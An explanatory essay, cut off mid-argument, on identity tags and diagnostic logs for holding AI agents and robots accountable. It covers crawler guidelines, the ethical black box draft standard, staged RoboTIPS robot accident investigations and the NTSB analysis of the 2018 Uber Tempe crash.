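# Identity tags and diagnostic logs as accountability mechanisms for autonomous AI agents

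## Why agents would carry identity tags and keep diagnostic logs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools or acting on its surroundings, without a person approving each step. Some agents drive cars or move robot arms, while others are software that sends emails, writes code or makes payments. When an agent causes harm, someone has to find out whose agent it was and why it acted as it did. Proposals for making this possible often include two mechanisms, identity tags and diagnostic logs. An identity tag (many proposals call it an agent ID) is a mark or credential that links an agent to the people who designed, deployed or run it. A diagnostic log is a time-stamped record of the agent's inputs, actions and internal states that people can use to explain a failure afterwards.

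Suppose a furniture shop pays a software company to run an agent that settles returns. One Monday a customer sends back a chair, and the agent pays the £90 refund to a stranger's card. The engineer who investigates starts with only the payment record, which includes the credential of the agent that ordered the payment. The credential identifies which of the forty copies running that morning was responsible, and lists the software company as its operator, the party running it at the time. The engineer then asks the company for that copy's log. It shows that at step six the agent looked up order number 4417, and the database returned two customers. The shop had bought a rival over the weekend and merged the two order books, so some order numbers now occurred twice. At step seven the agent chose the first customer on the list.

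Tracing the payment to the copy and its operator is attribution, which means establishing which agent, and which person or organisation behind it, produced an action. Using the log to find step seven is diagnosis, which means establishing why the agent acted as it did, well enough to correct the fault. Accountability is the duty of identifiable people to explain an agent's conduct and bear its consequences, so even after attribution and diagnosis, someone still has to decide who owes the customer £90.

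Achieving one of these does not guarantee the next. Without a log, the engineer would know which copy paid the stranger but not why, and the next duplicated number would cause the same error. Even with a full log, the parties could dispute the bill, because the log would contain evidence against all three companies but no rule for dividing the loss. The shop merged its order books without warning anyone, the software company wrote no instruction for a double match, and the company that trained the underlying model produced one that guesses when it should request clarification.

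A company can also be held accountable without anyone diagnosing the fault in its system. In November 2022 a passenger named Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares and relied on an inaccurate answer. A chatbot that answers questions is barely an agent, but a similar dispute could arise over one. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website (Sookman, 2024). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Moffatt had to show a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He did not have to show what had gone wrong inside the chatbot. The tribunal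 noted that Air Canada had given no information about the nature of its chatbot, and decided the case anyway. The ruling therefore gave engineers no guidance on how to prevent another wrong answer.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies to computers. They include causal responsibility for bringing about an outcome, liability responsibility for answering or paying for it, and role responsibility for the duties of a position. Air Canada was liable for a statement even though nobody had established what caused it.

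### What a tag points to and what a log holds

A tag may point to a model, an instance, or a developer, deployer or user, and an investigator can do different things with each. The model is the underlying trained system, which thousands of businesses may share. From its name, the engineer can learn where a recurring fault might lie, but almost nothing about who sent this particular agent. An instance is one running copy of a model or product, and the shop can use its number to stop that copy and find its log. The developer built the model or machine and can retrain or redesign it. The deployer put the agent into service and can change its instructions, narrow its permissions or switch it off. The user gave it the task (in the shop, the clerk who told it to clear Monday's returns) and may be the only person who knows what the request meant. Cars also have separate identifiers. The chassis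 number identifies the vehicle, the badge identifies its maker, and the number plate leads to a registered keeper, but none of them identifies the driver.

A useful log records the agent's inputs as well as its actions. The engineer could not have found the merged order books from the payment alone, without the two names that the database returned. Inputs also include the instructions the agent received, any documents it read and, in a robot, the sensor readings. The log should record the software version, because the company may have updated the agent since Monday, and a rerun on the new version proves little about the old one. It should also record human interventions, because the same payment would have a different explanation if a clerk had overridden the agent and picked the card by hand.

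Internal states are the hardest item to log. A robot can record its speed estimate or current plan. For an agent built on a language model, a system that produces text, the log is usually a transcript of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. That transcript may or may not explain why the agent chose the first customer at step seven.

Engineers and lawyers will want the same diagnostic logs. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017) gives the example of a vehicle whose designers build in a monitoring system, both to trace the events behind an accident and to decide who is accountable for it. However, the company that holds the log is often the one it may incriminate.

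### Origins in web crawlers and robots

Programmers asked for both mechanisms long before agents were very capable. In 1993 a single badly written crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, could strain the servers it visited. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, under the heading "Be Accountable", Koster (1993) told programmers to put the crawler's name in one field of each request and their own email address in another, so that server operators could reach them. He also asked for "ample logging", mostly so that the crawler's owner could see where it had been and keep it from getting stuck in loops. Eichmann soon refined the rule in *Ethical Web Agents*, saying that the activities of an agent that builds a public service, such as a search index, should be traceable to its operator, and those of an agent working for one person should be traceable to that person. All of this depended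 on voluntary compliance. Koster recorded a crawler that ran in January 1994 with neither field filled in, and Eichmann acknowledged that people might make their agents imitate human visitors to avoid detection.

Mamdani and Pitt (2000) made a more theoretical argument in *Responsible agent behavior*. They reasoned that some software agents have so many internal states that nobody can guarantee their future behaviour from their past behaviour, even after long observation. An agent with only a hundred independent yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ possible states, and a tester who checked a billion of them every second would need some forty trillion years. Complete compliance tests may therefore be impossible, and a tester can report only that the agent has not misbehaved yet. Mamdani and Pitt wanted responsibility to be assigned beforehand, with "an identifiable human taking responsibility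 for an agent's behavior", in a passage that Technology and Society quotes. The owner need not approve every action, but is responsible for everything the agent might do on the owner's behalf.

That makes up for the missing diagnosis as long as there is only one owner. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, had already described a system with many. He imagined an air traffic system called Alef, to which aircraft manufacturers, pilots, control-tower staff and even other agents contribute agents. Alef handles a new problem by analogy with an old one, and might attribute a plane's sudden loss of height to a fuel problem when the cause was a near collision. The fault lies in a temporary combination of agents. Courts ask whether a defendant should reasonably have foreseen the type of harm that occurred, and Karnow doubted that any contributor to Alef could have.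 (Philosophers later called a similar worry the "responsibility gap", the alleged absence of anyone who can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does.) He proposed a "Turing Registry" that would compensate victims without proof of causation. If every agent in Alef had a named owner, as Mamdani and Pitt would wish, an investigator would have a long list of names and no way to choose among them.

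Tags and logs also put users' privacy at risk, as the privacy authorities of the Netherlands and Ontario recognized early. *Intelligent Software Agents* (Borking, van Eck and Siepel, 1999) recommended digital signatures and certificates to prevent impersonation of agents, and detailed logs so that users could review what their agents had done. But it also listed the tracking and logging of people's network use among the major sources of privacy violations. An agent that buys concert tickets carries its user's name, address and tastes, so a tag that anyone can read exposes the user along with the agent. Borking and colleagues preferred an agent that acts anonymously or under a pseudonym unless a transaction specifically requires identification.

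Roboticists also proposed identity tags and logs for physical robots. In the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, compiled for the European Robotics Research Network with contributions from more than fifty scientists and technologists, Veruggio (2006) argued that a robot that learns from its surroundings and its own actions will in some situations behave in ways its designers cannot predict. For humanoid robots, he listed three problems: this unpredictability, the identification of robots, and the traceability of their evaluations and actions. He recommended identification numbers, like those on cars, and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. For networked robots, he listed the unpredictability of robot teams and the assignment of liability for their misbehaviour as problems, but recommended only updating fault-tolerance standards.

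Comparing an agent's log to an aircraft's flight recorder slightly overstates how useful the log would be. Crash investigators know how each part of an aircraft should behave and can check the recording against that, but nobody specifies everything a learning machine may do.

In September 2010, a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. They met in Britain at a retreat held by two research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The fifth rule, in the plain version reprinted in *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), is that "it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot". The UK licensing agency keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, while cat owners don't have to register. The drafters thought robots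 should be treated like cars, because people would want to stop a harmful robot and might also want compensation. They suggested a licence and register, perhaps only for robots that roam outdoors or work in places such as schools and hospitals. Another option was a searchable online licence that names the manufacturer and the person who acquired the robot.

*Principles of Robotics* notes that designer and user might share the fault, and that users may make robots do things the designers did not foresee. A register gives an injured person only "a place to start". None of the five rules requires a data recorder, but Alan Winfield, one of the drafters, later argued for one, which he called the ethical black box.

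Andra Keay, who runs the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, proposed in Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020) that robots in public spaces carry a licence plate that passers-by could read, linked to a database of owners and operators. In Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023), she argued that almost every other vehicle already has to be registered, and that anyone sharing a pavement with a robot should be able to find out whose it is.

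### Agents with no body to carry a plate

A licence plate works for a robot because a robot is one object in one place. An agent built on a language model is a program, and its operator can quickly start a thousand copies. A number shared by all the copies would identify the operator but not which copy acted. Giving each copy its own number would distinguish them, but someone would have to issue and withdraw numbers for agents that may exist for only a few minutes.

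A developer may not know that copies of its model exist. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* that anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and modify and use it without the developer's oversight. They also report that people can remove or forge the marks that help trace AI-generated content. A plain-text tag is just as easy to copy, so modern designs rely on cryptographic credentials.

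Language-model agents also hand work to one another. Suppose the shop's agent had passed the refund to a payment firm's agent, which had then asked a data company's agent to look up the customer. The payment record would carry the payment firm's credential, the double match would appear only in the data company's log, and the engineer would need all of these businesses to cooperate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports that workshop participants warned of a growing "traceability crisis" for this reason. Current authentication and logging rely on an identifiable human carrying out each online action, but agents work together across tools and organisations in ways that can hide the person or company behind them. Karnow's Alef, a 1996 thought experiment, had much the same structure.

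### When nobody foresaw the behaviour

Mamdani and Pitt, and later Veruggio, started from the fact that people could not predict what agents would do, and people still cannot. Bengio and colleagues find that it remains difficult to specify desired behaviour precisely enough for models to show it reliably across the range of real uses, and that models may behave unpredictably when they fail. The hard cases for tags and logs are therefore situations that an agent's designers did not foresee and that its training or tests did not cover, such as Monday's duplicated order numbers.

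A tag should work as well when an agent behaves unpredictably as at any other time, provided that someone attached it and nobody removed it, because it does not depend on what the agent did. A log is more likely to fall short, because its designers decide in advance what to record, based on the failures they can imagine. The refund log happened to include every name the database returned. If it had kept only the name the agent used, step seven would have looked like an ordinary look-up. Even from the full log, the engineer can see only that the agent took the first of two customers. Before the company trusts the agent again, it needs to know what the agent will do in the next unusual case that nobody anticipated. Staged accidents, a fatal crash and experiments with agents' logs provide some evidence of how much tags and logs help an investigator when the behaviour was not predictable.

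## Staged robot accidents that tested an onboard data recorder

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, who helped draft the British rules for robots, and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed that robots continuously record their sensor readings and relevant internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Veruggio had recommended a robot black box in 2006. Winfield and Jirotka called theirs "ethical", according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, because they thought it irresponsible to put robots among people without one. Their project, RoboTIPS, later built several, drafted a standard and staged accidents to test whether investigators could use the recordings.

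### What flight recorders have that robots lack

Larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958. Early recorders captured little more than navigation and the pilots' use of the controls, while modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). A flight recorder is rugged enough to survive a crash and stamps each record with the date and time. Its memory is limited, so new records overwrite the oldest. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds.

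Much of a flight recorder's value depends on the people who read it. The first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915, and its successors work under international conventions. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, stress that these agencies investigate to learn what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Nobody may use the information they collect in a major inquiry to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, point out that an inquiry can also rule out systematic faults and produce lessons for a whole aircraft model or the entire industry.

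In 2020 there was almost no system for investigating accidents involving robots that work among people. If a care robot hurt someone in an English care home, the home could report it to the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the expertise to investigate. The victim's family would depend on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which might not have fitted a recorder or have a procedure for an inquiry. Nobody collected figures on such accidents either. The team knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a newspaper reported it. Without records of accidents and near misses, a fault that one owner discovers may remain in every other robot of the same model.

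Winfield and Jirotka wanted the recorder to help establish accountability and responsibility, whereas air accident investigators don't aim to assign blame. A manufacturer that expects its recordings to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to record less.

### The draft standard of 2022

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for research on which data the recorder should store, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy. Winfield began with software for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), he suggested logging each decision as a code, a parameter and a reason, so that "2, 40, avoid obstacle right" would mean the robot decided to turn left by 40 degrees because of an obstacle on its right. In 2022, the team published draft 0.1 of an open standard and invited comments.

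The draft specifies three types of record. A single "meta data" record must include the names of the robot and its manufacturer, the recorder's version, and contact details for a responsible person. The recorder therefore contains its own identity tag. However, the robot's serial number and operator are optional, so an investigator might learn whom to contact but not which of that person's robots made the recording. A single "data data" record serves as an index, listing the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The remaining "robot data" records hold what the robot sensed, did and decided.

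Every field consists of a four-character label followed by a value in plain text. The draft includes this sample from a simple wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RD | (none) | Marks this as a robot data record |
| recS | 017:00000nnn | Seventeen fields; the sample leaves the character count blank |
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date on the recorder's clock |
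| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time on the recorder's clock, to the millisecond |
| batL | 255 | Battery level |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Measured angle of the left wheel |
| actV | 002:102.09 | Measured angle of the right wheel |
| irSe | 0.05 for sensors 1–5 and 8 | Infrared readings, one field per sensor |
| irSe | 0.23 for sensor 6, 0.15 for sensor 7 | Higher readings, presumably from a nearby object |
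| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Code for the decision, then the reason |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum, a number computed from the rest of the record to reveal corruption |

A comment beside the decision field explains that the robot was turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right, but the record itself holds only the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". The draft lets the manufacturer or operator choose what each code means, so an investigator would need that party's list of codes to learn that 0020 is a left turn. The investigator would also need a diagram of the sensors to learn that the obstacle was on the right, and would have to compare the wheel angles with those in the previous record to see which way the wheels were moving.

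The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds by default, and camera images every ten. The recorder saves a user's commands and the robot's replies as they occur. Flight recorders sample their main parameters several times a second, and some keep 25 hours of data. To cover the same period at one record every two seconds, a robot's recorder would need room for 45,000 records, but the draft sets no minimum capacity.

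The draft also requires little content. Apart from the record's size, date and time, the only compulsory fields in a robot data record are the robot's own clock time (which the sample omits) and the checksum. Motor positions, camera images and decisions are optional. Robots differ too much for a single list of sensors to suit them all, but a manufacturer could comply with the draft and still leave an investigator with almost no information.

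In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) specified only the data and their format, and acknowledged that the draft was incomplete. It doesn't cover hardware, so it doesn't require the recorder to survive a fall or a fire. The checksum it calls for is non-cryptographic and protects only against accidental damage. A company that edited its own log could compute a new checksum to match.

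The draft sets a stricter rule on interference, allowing data to flow from the robot to the recorder but never back, so that recording cannot change the robot's behaviour. This is difficult in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. According to *ros2probe* (2026), the framework's standard recording tools have to join the robot's internal network as an extra participant, which disturbs the system they are meant to observe. Winfield and colleagues also hoped that a robot could use its recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they noted that a robot reading its own log would break the one-way rule.

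### Rehearsals with a care robot and a toy dog

The team first tried its method on an imagined accident. In the 2020 framework, an elderly woman named Rose falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to call for help. A neighbour finds her on the floor, and a paramedic sees the robot wandering aimlessly. The robot's log shows that it had been losing its connection to the smart home's central hub for a day, that its navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it had repeatedly asked Rose aloud for help with the connection. The log has no record of her fall. The cleaner says she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week.

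The investigators then link these facts by asking whether each event would have happened without the one before it. They find two accidents with separate causes. Rose fell because she climbed on a chair to reach a cupboard. The robot raised no alarm because disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors and because its fall detection, like Rose's alarm bracelet, depended on the hub. They recommend adding a backup connection and sending messages to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose. The case illustrates the method well, but Winfield and colleagues invented the log and the conclusions, so it could not test whether real investigators would reach the same conclusions.

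In April 2022 the team staged a version of this accident with Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, and five volunteers. Only the volunteer who fell knew the plot. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log. Winfield reported that they correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident even though the testimony was not always reliable. He withheld their findings because the team planned to repeat the scenario. The team repeated it that July with new investigators, who also correctly identified the robot's role, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

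Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, 2020) originally planned to recruit someone with no background in robotics as the neighbour and a real healthcare professional as the paramedic. But in the pilot, colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played all five parts.

The second case, in June 2023, concerned a girl who becomes too attached to a robot dog, which then behaves differently because of a software virus. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation. The investigators used testimony and the log to identify why the dog misbehaved.

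### The exoskeleton accident

Winfield (2019) announced in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the third accident would involve a driverless car. The team instead used an upper-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer lift things, and staged the accident in Bristol on 21 February 2024. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) give a full account in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*.

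The exoskeleton reads electrical signals from the wearer's arm muscles and drives the elbows to match. Its recorder took twelve values once a second: four from the muscle sensors, the two decision signals that activate the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A small computer in the frame sent the values to a laptop over Bluetooth.

In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to put heavy boxes on high shelves while Mike scans the labels and supervises him. They quarrel, and in the scuffle Mike falls, hurts his back, and goes home. Paul's manager and colleagues urge him to take a break, but he resumes lifting without waiting for another supervisor. The exoskeleton loses power, a box hits Paul in the face, and the second supervisor finds him unconscious on the floor. The volunteers improvised their lines, and everyone except "Paul" knew only their own role. The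 two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved.

The witnesses disagreed about both events. Mike accused Paul of deliberately using the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him. Paul denied it and said Mike had been trying to throw him off balance. About the falling box, Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding normally and kept him from shielding his face. The senior manager suspected that Paul, still upset, had made a wrong movement and lost his grip. The paramedic could not move Paul's arm because the frame was too stiff.

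The log recorded no arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle, which counted against Mike's version. But a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, so the investigators could not tell whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped, and they reported low confidence. They reported high confidence for the second accident. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost all power while he was lifting a box. This supported Paul's account over the manager's.

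They recommended that co-workers keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing an exoskeleton, and that a manager's instruction to stop or to wait for a supervisor be mandatory. They also recommended that the exoskeleton have a fail-safe so that a power failure cannot freeze it under load, and an alarm that warns the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. Yet they also recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" record to show that the robot is switched on and working, because a row of zeros could come from a dead robot or a faulty recorder. Their confidence seems justified, but it depended partly on the stiff arm and Paul's testimony, which made a dead robot the more likely explanation. The log also cannot have shown that Paul was lifting when the power failed, because the stage managers, for safety, cut the power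 when he was not moving a box. That part of the finding must have come from testimony. The investigators did not need to find out why the power had failed, which would be the main question after a real accident.

Only the missing muscle data surprised the organisers as well as the investigators. This small, unforeseen failure weakened the log. The alarm was recommended on the assumption that the sensors had failed, but the recorder may simply not have captured their readings.

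The two investigators were not experts on exoskeletons and found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand. They asked for software that could plot values over time or play the recording back as an animation. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but they saw a risk in this because a log is persuasive and records only part of what happened.

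In *New paper*, Winfield (2024) thanks Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare, for leading all three investigations. Macrae's experience made the inquiries more realistic, but he had also co-written the framework they were testing, and the 2020 plan had ruled out project researchers as investigators. A co-author of the exoskeleton study played the manufacturer's expert and may have been more forthcoming than a company facing a lawsuit would be. The team did not give the same case to a second pair of investigators without the log, so we can't tell how much the log contributed to the investigators' success. The trials are decent evidence that a log can help people find a planted fault, but much weaker evidence about how often it would help after real accidents.

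### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Pepper followed a predefined behaviour, the toy dog had a virus and the exoskeleton lost power, so none of the three faults lay in something the robot had learned. This limits what the trials can show about recording decisions. A programmer who writes a rule that turns the robot left if sensor 6 reads high can label it "obstacle detected", and the recorded reason will be the real one. A neural network trained on examples has no such line of code to label, so another program would have to supply a reason afterwards.

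Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, warn that such an explanation may not match the actual decision. They worry that judges may trust it anyway, because people tend to think machines are more accurate than human witnesses, and they want investigators always to be able to extract the raw data. But the raw data may not be enough to explain the decision. The Next Web (2022) gives the example of a robot that hears a live voice, a radio and the wind at once. A recording of all three doesn't show an investigator which one the robot acted on. Replaying the inputs through the same software might help, but that would require a far more complete recording than a photograph every ten seconds.

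Webb and colleagues on the RoboTIPS project argued before the first trial that the safety mechanism is a social process of investigation, in which the log is only one source of evidence alongside witnesses and experts. The exoskeleton case supports this, since only people could have told the investigators about the quarrel and the missing supervisor. Witnesses are less useful for explaining why a robot chose an action. Investigators told the project that people describe social robots as shy or odd, whereas a flight crew would be unlikely to call its control system aggressive. When a robot's decision comes from a learned model, an inquiry could therefore have a log that doesn't show the reason for the decision and witnesses who can only guess at it.

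### Proposals since 2025

The recorder is still a proposal in more recent literature. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI systems with physical bodies, notes that the International Organization for Standardization announced plans in May 2025 for a standard on humanoid robots. The paper urges that future standards require black boxes that store a robot's sensor input and, if possible, its reasoning in the minutes before an accident. It also warns that the recorders would give intruders another place to steal data from, a serious risk for a robot that films inside people's homes.

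Engineers have their own reasons to keep such logs. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording sensors, controller variables and the state of the robot's behaviour program, ideally without losing any data. Its desired features include a slider for moving through the recording and a 3D reconstruction of the robot's posture, similar to the playback tool that the exoskeleton investigators wanted. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) proposes a common format that would describe the robot, its task, its actions and the outcome. The format is meant to let developers share data, but it could also spare accident investigators from decoding each manufacturer's logs.

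The 2022 draft has only one field for a responsible person, which is not enough when agents belonging to several companies contribute to the same accident. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record for such systems and presents it as a successor to the ethical black box that would attribute incidents as well as log them. It would use blockchain technology to trace the causes of an incident, and would supply the same record to no-blame safety investigations and to courts and insurers seeking to assign blame.

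## The 2018 Tempe crash and behaviour nobody foresaw

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report twenty months later. Unlike the RoboTIPS trials, where the organisers had planted the faults, the crash involved behaviour that nobody had predicted. Uber's engineers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The investigators could still explain most of the car's behaviour afterwards.

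### What the car recorded

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar (a laser that measures distances), eight radars, eleven cameras and its own driving software. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber gave investigators data for the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads, and played back the sensor readings from the moments before the crash. The investigators also had video from a separate set of cameras, one of which faced the safety driver, and a record of everything on the tablet she used to communicate with the software. Volvo's own control units had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. Uber's and Volvo's recordings of the car's motion agreed, which was a useful check because Uber had supplied the main log and had an obvious interest in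 its contents.

Federal guidance at the time listed data recording among twelve safety topics for developers to address, but compliance was voluntary. Uber presumably kept such detailed records because it needed them to develop its software.

The records contradicted the safety driver's account. She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet had logged no activity by her since she switched the software back on 19 minutes earlier. Video showed her placing a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip, and her streaming account played a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

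One of the recordings was itself misleading. In the forward-facing video, the woman emerges from the dark only about two seconds before the impact, and anyone judging from that alone might have concluded that no driver could have stopped. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour a few days later found that they could see much better than the camera had. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. (He or she was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so this is an upper limit.)

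### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected an object, classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", predicted its path, and planned the car's movements accordingly. The prediction depended heavily on the class. The software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the class changed.

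The NTSB used the log to reconstruct what happened to the woman's classification:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way | Detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | Discarded her earlier positions |
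| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the left lane | Discarded her positions at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | Discarded her positions again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
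| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Recognised an emergency; held back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Sounded an alert; planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | (no change) | (no change) | Safety driver turned the wheel |

Two design choices made each other worse. Each time the software relabelled the woman, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it still assumed she would stay in a lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have given her the goal of crossing, because she was away from a crosswalk. It could then have predicted her path only from her measured speed and direction, and only if the label held.

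The speeds in the table show that the car slowed by more than 4 mph before the safety driver touched the wheel. The log also contained the car's plans, including one, made 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. An investigator with only the speed record could have mistaken the slowing for a late reaction to the woman.

After the software detected the emergency, it made no response for one second. Uber had added this pause, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software calculated that the hardest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the collision. Uber had programmed the car to slow gradually in that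 situation, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The NTSB could not determine whether the slowdown started before the safety driver took control, and she did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Removing the pause would not have been enough to save the woman. Uber capped the car's deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. The car therefore needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach maximum deceleration, but it had only 1.2 seconds. In that time it could have slowed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase from 5 to 20, which cuts the 1.4 seconds to about a third of a second.

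### From software rules to company decisions

Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians in the road. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for them. So one part of Uber was teaching drivers to handle a situation that its software was not designed for.

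The NTSB accepted that experimental software will fail to identify some objects, and asked what else should have protected the woman. The Volvo had a factory-fitted system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with twenty variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes the results optimistic, but Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, also tested the same model on a closed track, where it either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

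The other safeguard was the safety driver. Until autumn 2017 Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation very poorly and are worse at detecting its failures when failures are rare. Uber could have checked on its drivers through the inward-facing cameras, but supervisors seldom watched the video. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught eighteen drivers breaking the rule on phones. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of this driver, who had completed the route 73 times. Uber also had no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

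The NTSB's formal statement of probable cause begins with the safety driver's failure to watch the road. The agency listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against inattention, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB included the misclassification in its findings but not in this statement. Leaving it out seems right for an agency trying to make road tests safer, though an engineer repairing the software would start with the misclassification.

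None of this settled who was to blame. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages over the accidents it investigates. The practical consequences came from Arizona's governor, who ordered the suspension of Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and from Uber, which suspended the safety driver and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May.

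Uber could use the findings to correct the faults. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without delay even if braking can only reduce the force of an impact. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, and put a second person back in the car. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking early enough to avoid her. This is good evidence that the diagnosis was correct, although Uber ran the simulation itself. It is harder to know whether the changes had drawbacks. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, and the car had reached nearly 45 mph on the fatal trip.

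### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers had expected cases like this to leave nobody who could fairly take the blame. The best-known version of the argument dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that learn. It has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternative actions.
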